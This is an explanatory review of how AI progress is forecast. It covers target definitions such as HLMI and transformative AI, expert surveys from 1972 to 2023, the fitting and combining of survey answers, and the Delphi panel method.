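# Academic reviews of how to forecast AI progress, compared with forecasts based on computing power

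## What is being forecast, and by which methods

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability or have a given effect on the world. The practice is as old as the field. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the Dartmouth conference of the 1950s, where attendees answered a poll about future progress, and to a survey that the computer scientist Donald Michie held after a lecture and published in 1973. The paper counts twelve major surveys from 2006 onwards, and surveys are only one of the methods in use. Governments, companies and research funders consult such forecasts when deciding how soon to prepare for powerful AI.

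A forecast needs a target, which is an event or quantity defined well enough that someone can later check whether the forecast was right. The question "When will AI reach human level?" is too vague because it leaves open which human is the standard (a typical worker or the best in the profession), how many kinds of work count, whether one system must do them all, how much the work may cost, and whether a laboratory demonstration is enough. Researchers have settled these points in different ways, and the resulting dates can be decades apart.

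### Human-level targets

The usual target in surveys is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. They defined HLMI as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

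Other surveys have used HLMI to mean something easier to achieve. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who polled experts about a decade earlier, used it for a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the "H" stood for "human-level". Most respondents saw a definition that required machines, collectively, to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. Machines that failed at one such task in twenty would meet that definition but not the one Grace and colleagues set. A group of people who had answered a previous survey saw the older "every task" wording, so the paper uses HLMI in two senses.

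Full automation of labour is a related target, also defined by feasibility. Grace and colleagues call an occupation fully automatable when unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labour means that this holds for every occupation. The 2023 respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. One would expect similar dates, since occupations are made up of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly so.

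That gap has exceeded sixty years in all three rounds of the survey (2016, 2022 and 2023), and the survey reports do not establish why. It may be an effect of framing. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those who answered about labour had first considered the prospects for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then tried to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents may also not connect tasks and jobs as closely as the definitions do. Neither 2047 nor 2116 alone can be taken as the date by which researchers expect human-level AI.

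The looser term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) does not identify a single forecasting target. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in circulation. One requires AI to be able to do most economically valuable work, and another requires it to match the best human professionals in virtually all cognitive tasks. A third uses a battery of tests from the psychology of intelligence, with a well-educated adult as the standard. Others depend on a single ability, such as automating AI research.

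### Transformative AI

Some forecasters define their target by its consequences instead of comparing machines with people. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He meant, roughly, AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A funder choosing among causes cares about the size of an effect, and Karnofsky thought AI could have an enormous effect while lacking many human abilities, for instance by speeding up a few important sciences.

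Because that definition leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed one, which AI can satisfy in any of several ways:

- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI systems could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of total wages, at roughly the cost of human labour.
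- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI could become the main driver of the transition.

Karnofsky acknowledged that the short and detailed definitions of transformative AI do not strictly imply each other. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser says that most people who encounter the term imagine something far too small, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" is so common. To show the scale, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment through recorded history. In these charts, the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war.

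Later writers adopted the term "transformative AI" but defined it differently. The survey paper *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) counts AI as transformative if it replaces humans in at least 50% of economically useful work. The political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote of "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" but didn't specify how much change is radical. Some modellers set the threshold at a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

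In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) tried to bring order to this by drawing on the history of technology. They argue that all transformative changes are practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo them with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. Nobody can now remove electricity from society without a catastrophic loss of life, or return warfare to what it was before nuclear weapons. Transformative changes differ in breadth (how many parts of life they touch) and extremity (how large they are for their period). From these dimensions, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone derive three levels of transformative change.

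| Level | What changes | Historical comparison | How AI might bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | One domain, such as warfare or education, practically irreversibly | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare | Wide use of AI surveillance, or swarms of armed drones |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life and society; a general rise in productivity would be one sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Practical language interfaces, or machine decision-making across many industries |
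| Radically transformative AI | As above, and so extreme that measures of human progress and well-being shift radically, or seemingly permanent social trends reverse | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together can do the majority of economically relevant tasks |

On this scale, Karnofsky's "transformative AI" belongs in the bottom row. Predicting transformative AI in his sense by a certain year is a much stronger claim than using the same term to predict AI with an impact like electricity's, which belongs in the middle row. The scale is more useful for classifying forecasts than for judging whether they have come true. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each level by a technology's *potential*, since nobody can be certain of its effects in advance, and they give no cut-off for "most important aspects of life". Two observers could look at the same economy and disagree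 about whether it had reached the middle level.

### A capability, its use and its consequences

Forecast dates also differ because forecasters are predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. The first is when some system first has a capability, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when the capability becomes part of widely used products or working routines. The third is the start of social change, when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

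The intervals between these events can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the sector first used electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but a product can have many users well before it changes the economy. The history of electricity therefore shows that a long delay is possible, but not how long it will be for AI.

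AI researchers mostly forecast capabilities, while economists mostly forecast economic change. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. HLMI and full automation of labour, as Grace and colleagues word them, are both capability targets. The RAND report itself wrongly describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, even though Grace and colleagues told respondents to disregard adoption. Some respondents may have considered adoption anyway, which would help to explain the late date.

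Transformative AI can be defined by its effect on society or by its capability. Karnofsky's short definition requires a transition in society to happen, while his criterion about jobs and wages requires only that AI systems could do the work.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

Textbooks divide forecasting methods into judgmental and statistical. Judgmental forecasts come from people's opinions, and collecting those opinions in a structured way is called expert elicitation. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average crosses 50%. In a Delphi study, a panel answers in rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers before each new round. The forecast date is usually the median answer from the final round.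 Prediction markets and forecasting tournaments also collect opinions, but they reward people whose forecasts turn out to be right.

Statistical forecasts are made from data, most simply by trend extrapolation. The forecaster picks an indicator, meaning a measured series such as benchmark scores, investment or computing power, and extends its past trend to find the year it will pass some threshold. In the first edition of their textbook on AI, published in 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. It pointed to 1997 as the year a program would overtake Garry Kasparov, and one did. Chess suits this method because one accepted rating scale covers both people and programs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that nothing similar exists for HLMI, so a forecaster must first argue that a certain value of the indicator amounts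 to human-level ability.

Hybrid methods combine statistical and judgmental forecasting, typically by having experts adjust a statistical model's output. This is normal practice outside AI. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the discipline, cites a survey of practice in which 55.6% of forecasts were hybrids.

Compute-based models are harder to classify. They combine an estimate of how many calculations it would take to train an advanced AI system (its training compute, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP) with a projection of when someone will be able and willing to pay for that many. The result is a forecast date, or a spread of dates if the inputs are uncertain. A 2023 review by the research group Epoch AI classes such work as "model-based" rather than "judgment-based". But in the best-known example, by Ajeya Cotra, the candidate estimates of the compute required run from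 about 10^24 to 10^52 FLOP, and she had to decide how much weight to give each. In the textbook terms, her model is a hybrid, because it projects costs largely from data but estimates the compute requirement largely by judgement.

Practitioners of scenario analysis describe several courses that events might take, so that decision-makers can prepare for more than one. The method does not produce a date. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it an auxiliary technique in their account of the field, but list it among the judgmental methods when reporting their experts' ratings.

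### Two literatures, and what "outside" means

Two groups of researchers have reviewed these methods as ways of predicting AI. One works in technology forecasting, business schools and policy research. Its members draw on a tradition older than modern AI, including the Delphi technique, which RAND researchers had developed for forecasting by the 1960s. They publish in academic journals, especially *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. The other group works mainly in organisations that depend on philanthropy. Epoch AI, for example, is a nonprofit whose largest recent gifts come from Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders* page. Cotra wrote her model for the same funder under its earlier name. Much of the second group's work has appeared on organisations' websites, blogs and discussion forums, so a search of indexed journals will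 miss it, but it has shaped expectations in industry and government.

The journal literature on this subject is the smaller of the two. In *Forecasting AI progress* (2021), a research agenda published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues noted a "dearth" of broad AI forecasting studies in that journal, which they called the field's leading academic outlet. Their tentative explanation was that AI is unusually hard to model as one technology, because many of its branches could each have effects on the scale of electricity. The journal had already published some related work, including a 2011 survey on human-level AI by Seth Baum and co-authors and a much-cited 2017 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of which occupations machines could take over.

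People often describe the philanthropic work as coming from the effective-altruist community, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how money and careers can do the most good. A study can be outside that community in some respects and inside it in others, depending on its authors, its funders, the experts consulted and where it was published. The agenda has university authors and appeared in a journal, but when its authors announced it on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers with close ties to effective altruism, they wrote that most of the 15 experts on their panel belonged to "this community". The survey by Grace and colleagues is mixed in a different way. Its lead author works at AI Impacts, a nonprofit known for AI forecasting, but the paper appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, and respondents needed only to have published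 at leading AI venues.

Place of publication is the easiest of these to check but the least informative about independence. A journal article and a blog post can contain the same opinions if their panels draw on the same few dozen specialists.

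## The case for surveying AI researchers

Surveying several hundred researchers is an obvious remedy when forecasts depend on the same few dozen specialists. People who build AI systems know which methods have failed, which problems remain unsolved after years of work, and often what their colleagues are about to publish. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) conceded that expert judgements about human-level AI are highly uncertain, but called expert opinion "one of the best sources of guidance we have".

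A survey can be useful even if researchers are poor forecasters, because it shows how far they disagree. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers collected by Grace and colleagues. A quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. Part of that range comes from differences in question wording. Even so, a minister who had consulted only two or three of these people could have heard very low or very high estimates, depending on whom they asked.

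Organisers can also repeat a question to see whether opinion has moved. The 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) drew 352 responses, from 21% of the researchers contacted. Three years later, Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 again and were able to compare the old and new answers of 49 of them. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that the date by which this group, taken together, gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076. The shift could be chance, since the group is so small, but it cannot be due to a change in who replied.

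The 2019 researchers also surveyed a new sample, which predicted human-level AI by 2060. The 2016 sample had predicted 2058, under a somewhat different definition. The predicted date for AI writing a New York Times bestseller changed much more, moving 25 years earlier, from 2059 to 2034.

### Surveys from 1972 to 2017

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Later papers describe the respondents as his lecture audience. The article grew out of a lecture series, but Michie described them only as working in or close to machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether he ran the poll.

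Respondents to Michie's poll estimated how many years would pass before computers showed intelligence at an adult human level. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, read the answers off Michie's graph as 0%, 1%, 17%, 19% and 25% for 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. Those figures add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people rather than percentages. If so, 71% of respondents expected to wait about 50 years or longer. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of the predictions had not yet been proved wrong, despite early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism. Michie treated the poll as a stopgap. He wanted an objective basis for forecasting, but without one he could only "record samples of subjective opinion".

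Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington. The group was small enough that they could send each respondent individual follow-up questions and learn the reasoning behind the forecasts, which a questionnaire asking only for years would have missed. Some respondents expected AI to do Nobel-quality science before it passed the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to pass as a person. They reasoned that a machine taking the test would have to imitate human failings and hide whatever it did better than people. The study's weakness is its choice of respondents. AI Impacts warns in *AGI-09 Survey* that people who attend such a conference are probably selected for optimism about human-level AI.

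Müller and Bostrom ran a broader survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies, but 72 of these came from participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence and only 29 from the hundred most-cited authors in AI. They worried that sceptics had not replied. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, had told them that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. To find out what non-respondents thought, they pressed 28 of them by personal email, but got only three more replies, too few to settle the matter. They described their aim as gauging perceptions and advised readers to take the results with some grains of salt.

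Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, suspected that the large conference group in Müller and Bostrom's survey had made its forecast dates earlier. He kept their easier version of HLMI (typical human performance in most professions) and surveyed authors from two leading AI conferences, robotics specialists, and readers of a news article about a poker-playing program.

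| Survey and group | Number | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues, Turing test | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| – conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| – most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Walsh, AI authors | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| – robotics specialists | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
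| – readers of the article | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Walsh's AI authors gave a date for even odds 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's full sample, which nearly matched the article's readers. Expertise may not explain the whole gap, which shrinks by about half if Walsh's AI authors are compared with Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors, who gave 2050. The two surveys also offered different answer options. Walsh's respondents chose among seven years or periods from 2025 to "after 2100", plus "never", while Müller and Bostrom allowed any year up to 5000 and left "never" out of their medians. When asked for the date with 90% odds, 16.5% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents chose "never".

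### The 2018 survey

In *Forecasting extreme labor displacement*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2020) surveyed both mainstream AI researchers and specialists in human-level AI. In the summer of 2018, they approached randomly chosen attendees at three conferences. Two were large general meetings held back to back in Stockholm, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The third was a joint conference in Prague on human-level AI (HLAI), which included that year's meeting on artificial general intelligence.

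The survey in the 2019 preprint *Forecasting Transformative AI* collected 406 email addresses, 286 in Stockholm and 120 in Prague, and received 203 responses, of which 164 were complete (119 from Stockholm and 45 from Prague). The 40% completion rate is high for this kind of survey, but the 406 people had already agreed to take part, so the rate among everyone approached could well have been lower. The preprint also lists completion rates of 37.5% for the Stockholm conference and 50.6% for the Prague one, but its own counts give 42% and 37.5%.

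The researchers wanted forecasts of transformative AI, but kept that term and "artificial general intelligence" out of the questionnaire. Writers use "transformative AI" ambiguously, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone later complained, so respondents could have interpreted it differently. Labels for human-level AI also tie a questionnaire to particular groups and opinions, and some researchers resist the idea of human-level AI altogether, problems Müller and Bostrom had encountered earlier.

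So the questions were about "human tasks", defined as distinct tasks that people were then paid to do. AI had to perform them at least as well as a typical human. Tasks are smaller than jobs, so an AI system might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. Respondents forecast when AI systems could *collectively* do 50%, 90% and 99% of human tasks, and when a single, broadly capable system could do 90% and 99%. The researchers thought that the lower levels would suit people who work on specialised systems, who might forecast the technology they know without having to imagine AI that improves itself or a state effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Respondents also answered test questions about near-term events and questions about computing power.

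The first question asked what share of human tasks AI could do in 2018 and would be able to do in five and ten years. The median answers were 21.5%, 40% and 60%. Individual answers covered the whole possible range, which the preprint acknowledges leaves them with minimal value for quantitative forecasting. The spread for 2018 is the most informative because that part of the question required no prediction. Respondents disagreed about what existing systems could do, or about how to count tasks, for which the preprint gives no rule. A straight line between the five-year and ten-year medians gives 52% for 2026, but nobody can check that figure without a rule for counting tasks.

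For the five levels, respondents gave the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance.

| Human tasks AI could do | Median, 10% chance | Median, 50% chance | Median, 90% chance | Mean, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, several systems | 5 years | 10 years | 28.5 years | 22 years |
| 90%, several systems | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 65 years |
| 90%, one system | 15 years | 32.5 years | 60 years | 61 years |
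| 99%, several systems | 25 years | 50 years | 99 years | 78 years |
| 99%, one system | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years | 106 years |

Counting from 2018, the median forecasts give a 50% chance of AI that can do 90% of human tasks by 2043 and 99% by 2068. The journal abstract gives the same two dates, but it lists 15 years for a 10% chance of reaching the 99% level, while the preprint's table lists 25. In the table, the 15-year figure is for a single system that can do 90% of tasks.

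The means are much later than the medians because answers could not go below zero, but the researchers kept any answer up to 5,000 years. Among 150 respondents, one answer of 5,000 years adds 33 years to the mean. The medians are in a sensible order, but the means are not. The mean date for one system that can do 90% of tasks is four years earlier than the mean date for several systems, even though one such system would also satisfy the question about several and so cannot arrive first.

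Fifteen of the 164 people gave answers beyond 5,000 years, and all fifteen did so for both 99% levels. The researchers read these answers as "never" and removed them. Keeping these people in as the latest answers would have either left the medians unchanged or made them later.

### Who gave the shorter dates

To see which respondents expected AI sooner, the researchers fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. The characteristics were occupational role, region of residence, gender and conference. The researchers dropped seven people whose jobs lay outside AI. The outcomes were the logarithm of the 50% date and, as a measure of uncertainty, the logarithm of the gap between the 10% and 90% dates.

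The conference a respondent attended was the only characteristic with a consistent effect. For a single system able to do 99% of tasks, the coefficient for attending HLAI was −0.774. If the logarithms are natural, HLAI attendees expected such a system 0.46 times as far in the future as otherwise similar people at the Stockholm meetings did. For several systems able to do 50% of tasks, the factor was 0.69, and the evidence for a difference was weaker (p = 0.06). Researchers who choose to work on human-level AI expect it sooner, as Walsh had supposed, but their forecasts for nearer targets differ less from those of other researchers.

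The journal article describes the HLAI forecasts as both shorter and more precise. Much of that precision follows from the forecasts being shorter. Somebody who halves all three answers also halves the gap between them, but the gap stays the same size relative to the answers. For the single 99% system, the effect on the gap (−0.758) nearly equals the effect on the date, and for several systems at 99% the two effects are identical. The gap shrank noticeably more than the date only for several systems at the 50% and 90% levels.

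Together, the respondents' characteristics explained between 6% and 16% of the variation in the dates they gave. People with the same kind of job, from the same region and at the same conference still disagreed widely. The choice of conference can therefore change a survey's headline forecast, but surveying more similar people would not remove most of the disagreement.

### From three answers to a curve

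Researchers estimate probabilities for the years between and beyond each respondent's three answers by fitting a cumulative curve, which gives the probability that the event has happened by each date. The 2016 and 2018 surveys both used the gamma distribution, whose curve starts at zero in the year of the survey and climbs towards 100%. A *shape* parameter controls how the probability is spread over time, and a *scale* parameter stretches the curve along the time axis. A computer searches for the values of the two parameters that minimize the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the curve.

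Take a respondent who gave 10, 25 and 50 years, the medians for several systems able to do 90% of tasks. The best-fitting curve has a shape of about 3 and a scale of about 9.3 years. With the shape at exactly 3, the probability that the event has happened within *t* years is

F(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*x*) (1 + *x* + *x*²/2), where *x* = *t*/9.3.

At 10, 25 and 50 years this comes to 9.5%, 50.3% and 90.4%, close to the 10%, 50% and 90% that the respondent stated.

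The curve also gives probabilities for years that the survey questions didn't cover. For 2026, eight years after the survey, *x* is 0.86 and the probability is about 6%. This respondent would have been surprised to see such systems by now, but their absence would barely change the forecast. Ruling out the first eight years moves the curve's midpoint by only about a year, from 2043 to 2044. It will be much longer before forecasts like this one can be judged by their results.

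This example is easy to fit. A curve with two parameters can pass through any two answers, but it passes through a third only if that answer happens to lie on the same curve. Adamczewski found bad misses in more than 15% of the 2023 responses. One respondent gave a 90% chance after 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Squared error allows this because it treats a miss of a few percentage points the same near 100% as near 50%, although near 100% such a miss turns a real doubt into almost none. He tried a fitting rule that penalises these errors properly, and then curves flexible enough to pass through all three points. Neither changed the combined forecast much, since most of the original fits were acceptable.

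Another distortion, which is harder to repair, is that every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so it cannot represent the view of someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that machines will never reach the target. Zhang and colleagues caution readers about the distant ends of their curves for this reason.

### Combining the curves

The 2016 researchers combined many curves into a single forecast by taking the mean probability in each year. In 2018 the researchers took the median instead, following *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora, Fransen and colleagues, 2013). An invented panel of three respondents illustrates the difference. Respondent A is the person above. B's curve is A's compressed, with answers of 4, 10 and 20 years, and C's is A's stretched, with answers of 40, 100 and 200 years.

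| Year | A | B | C | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 36% | 0.1% | 6% | 14% |
| 2043 | 50% | 96% | 3% | 50% | 50% |
| 2068 | 90% | 100% | 15% | 90% | 69% |

The mean and the median both reach 50% in 2043, so readers of a report that gave only that year couldn't tell which method it used. In 2026 the mean probability is more than twice the median because B's short timeline raises it, but by 2068 C's scepticism has pulled the mean below the median. For every milestone Adamczewski plotted from the 2023 survey, the median likewise began below the mean and later overtook it, and it gave a more concentrated forecast.

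Averaging the years instead of the probabilities does not avoid the problem, since a few answers of thousands of years would push every average date far into the future. Taking the median gives the same result whether it is applied to the years or the probabilities. Adamczewski preferred the median for that convenience, but rated his confidence that it was an improvement as "very low".

Hora and colleagues offer a stronger argument for the median, which is that it is better calibrated than the mean when experts are independent and well calibrated. Experts are well calibrated if, for example, events to which they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. AI researchers read the same papers and react to the same results, so they are unlikely to be independent, and their calibration on events decades away is unknown. The mean, however, is the correct probability to use if every respondent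 is equally likely to have the right curve. This matters to someone preparing for an early arrival, because the median would stay at 6% in 2026 whether B had said 36% or 99%.

In the 2018 survey, the median method gave 10.2, 24.8 and 49.4 years for several systems able to do 90% of tasks, almost exactly the medians of the raw answers. For one system able to do 99% of tasks, the combined estimate for a 50% chance was 56 years, compared with a raw median of 50. AI Impacts lists the survey under 2074 in its table of surveys on human-level AI, which matches the 56-year figure. The survey's abstract instead gives 25 years for 90% of tasks, which is 2043.

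## The case for structured expert panels and mixed methods

Respondents to the 2018 survey disagreed even about what share of human tasks AI could already do. Each person answered once and alone, so the researchers had no way of finding out why they disagreed, and taking the mean or median of such answers cannot recover the reasons behind them. A Delphi study has multiple rounds, in which panel members can explain their answers and respond to one another's reasons.

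### How a Delphi study works

The Delphi method is based on the premise that repeatedly questioning hand-picked, anonymous experts should produce a consensus that policymakers can treat as a form of evidence (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023, *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*). The classic procedure has five steps.

1. The organiser, usually called the facilitator, chooses a panel of people who know the subject. Most panels have 15 to 20 members, according to the literature summarised in *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025), but some have had hundreds or even thousands. Methodologists disagree about whether a larger panel gives more reliable results.
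2. Panel members answer a first questionnaire separately, without knowing who else gave which answer. Open questions at this stage let the experts decide which issues matter. If the aim is a forecast, the facilitator asks for a year or a probability, with reasons.
3. The facilitator merges duplicate answers and sends everyone a summary. For numerical answers, this usually contains the median, some measure of the spread, and the arguments of people whose answers lay far from the middle.
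4. Panel members answer again, and may keep or change what they said.
5. The facilitator repeats the summary and revision until agreement reaches some threshold or the answers stop moving. Many facilitators instead fix the number of rounds beforehand, because busy experts drop out.

Experts on a panel can revise their answers to agree more closely without making the panel's forecast more accurate. Suppose five experts expect a milestone in 2030, 2034, 2040, 2060 and 2100. The median is 2040 and the answers span 70 years. If everyone then moves halfway towards the median, the new answers are 2035, 2037, 2040, 2050 and 2070. The span halves to 35 years, so the panel looks far more certain, but its median forecast is still 2040.

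Suppose instead that the expert who said 2060 describes an obstacle that the three more optimistic members had overlooked. They revise their answers to 2045, 2048 and 2052, the other two change nothing, and the median becomes 2052. If the obstacle is real, the forecast has improved. Delphi helps when people who know less about a question change their answers more than people who know more. Agreement alone doesn't show that this has happened, since people also change their answers to avoid standing out.

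### Does it make forecasts more accurate?

In an ordinary meeting, senior or talkative people can dominate, and someone who has defended a view in public may not want to abandon it. Members of a Delphi panel can exchange arguments without either problem because they don't know who made each one. An ordinary survey also protects people from group pressure, but respondents learn nothing from one another and ambiguous questions don't get clarified. With a second round, the 2018 researchers could have agreed with their respondents on a rule for counting tasks.

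The Delphi method requires a great deal of trust in the facilitator. *The Delphi method*, part of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, points out that because panel members never meet, the facilitator has to pass on whatever they need to know. If the facilitator leaves a good argument out of the summary, the rest of the panel will never see it.

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright's 1999 review of experimental studies, provides the main evidence on accuracy. It compared Delphi panels with "statistical groups", in which people answer separately and the researcher combines their answers. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with groups that met and talked in the usual way, Delphi was more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better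 than other structured group methods.

The comparison with statistical groups matters most here, because every survey of AI researchers described so far produced that kind of forecast. If Delphi had no advantage, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would arise by chance about 1.3% of the time. For 5 to 1, the probability is 22%, so the evidence that Delphi beats ordinary meetings is much weaker than the evidence that it beats simple averaging. Counting wins also ignores their size, and journals may have been more likely to publish studies in which Delphi won.

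A later experiment, reported in Graefe's *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, found no significant overall difference in accuracy between the four methods. (In a nominal group, people write down their views alone before discussing them.) The 227 participants worked in groups, 11 for each method, on ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. Delphi equalled face-to-face meetings on eight questions and beat them on the other two. However, the task did not depend on participants knowing different things, so they had little to teach one another. Delphi should be more useful to a panel on AI, where a chip designer and a labour economist each know things that the other does not.

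Green, Armstrong and Graefe recommended wider use of Delphi in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* (2007, though later AI forecasting papers date it to 2015). They judged it better than traditional meetings and saw some advantages over prediction markets. A market produces a price, whereas Delphi panellists also explain their reasoning, which a sceptical user can examine. They acknowledged that panel members may conform under group pressure.

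This evidence doesn't show which part of the procedure improves accuracy. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied Rowe and Wright's review, reports that few studies have tested Delphi's accuracy and that many of those don't describe the conditions under which the panel worked. Rowe and Wright add that the typical laboratory Delphi differs in important ways from the original concept. Somebody planning a panel on human-level AI can therefore expect a modest gain over averaging separate answers, but only by assuming that results from short experiments carry over to questions whose answers may be decades away.

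### The 2021 research agenda

The best-known use of Delphi in AI forecasting produced a research agenda, *Forecasting AI Progress*, rather than a forecast. Ross Gruetzemacher, Florian Dorner, Niko Bernaola-Alvarez, Charlie Giattino and David Manheim used Delphi to find out which questions researchers in the field should study and which methods they should use. They invited 32 people with experience in economics, technological forecasting, AI forecasting or related foresight work, and 15 took part, most of them from the AI safety community mentioned earlier. Five participants came from universities, four from industry, four from nonprofits and two from governments.

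The first questionnaire asked:

- whether forecasting AI progress is, or could be, a well-defined research topic;
- which questions researchers should prioritise;
- which methods they should use to answer them;
- which important topics people were neglecting.

Panel members could write as much as they liked. They broadly agreed that the topic was well defined or could become so. Roughly 60% of the responses on methods favoured statistical modelling, 25% judgement and 15% a mixture.

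Four facilitators grouped the answers into lists of questions and methods, then put the lists in a shared document for anonymous discussion, which drew only two minor comments. Twelve of the fifteen then scored the items from 1 to 5 on importance and on feasibility. They could skip items and often did, so no method received more than nine scores for importance.

The study ended without a round in which participants saw the group's scores and scored again, so it lacked the revision step that is the main argument for Delphi. Its first round let experts choose the topics, which is a real advantage over a questionnaire written by outsiders, but the scores come from a single survey of twelve people.

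The panel scored 38 questions, averaging 3.83 for importance and 3.35 for feasibility. These eight questions include the three rated most important and some informative contrasts.

| Question | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| How best to validate forecasts of AI progress | 4.62 | 3.84 |
| How to use forecasts to inform decision-makers and develop suitable measures | 4.54 | 3.34 |
| Which questions or targets matter for practical, near-term decisions | 4.48 | 3.83 |
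| Which performance measures are relevant and most effective | 4.26 | 3.54 |
| How effective existing methods are at forecasting technology | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| How effective long-term forecasting of AI can be | 4.10 | 2.13 |
| What the implications of timelines are | 3.68 | 3.14 |
| Whether a "minimum viable timeline" exists for decision-makers to use | 3.00 | 2.50 |

With so few scorers, some of these differences are not meaningful. The standard error of a mean estimates how much it would vary if other, similar experts had done the scoring, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scorers. Eight people scored the importance of validation, with a standard deviation of 0.74, so the standard error is 0.74/√8 = 0.26. For informing decision-makers it is 0.73/√8, also 0.26, yet the two means differ by only 0.08. If one of the eight had scored informing decision-makers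 one point higher, its mean would have risen by 0.125 and the order would have reversed.

Validation scored clearly above the average question. The gap was 0.79 over the average of 3.83, or three standard errors, and the 95% confidence interval for validation's score runs from about 4.0 to the top of the scale. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the highest of 38 means is likely to be partly due to chance, such as being scored by people who give high marks to everything.

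The panel's interest in validation makes sense. A forecaster choosing between a survey and an extrapolation needs to know which has worked better, but hardly any long-range AI forecasts have both a precise target and a known outcome. Gruetzemacher and colleagues made validation their highest priority. They called it the most important and most feasible question, although seven other questions in their table have higher feasibility scores. The experts also wanted to know how effective long-term forecasting can be, but they doubted that research could answer this and gave the question the lowest feasibility score of all, 2.13.

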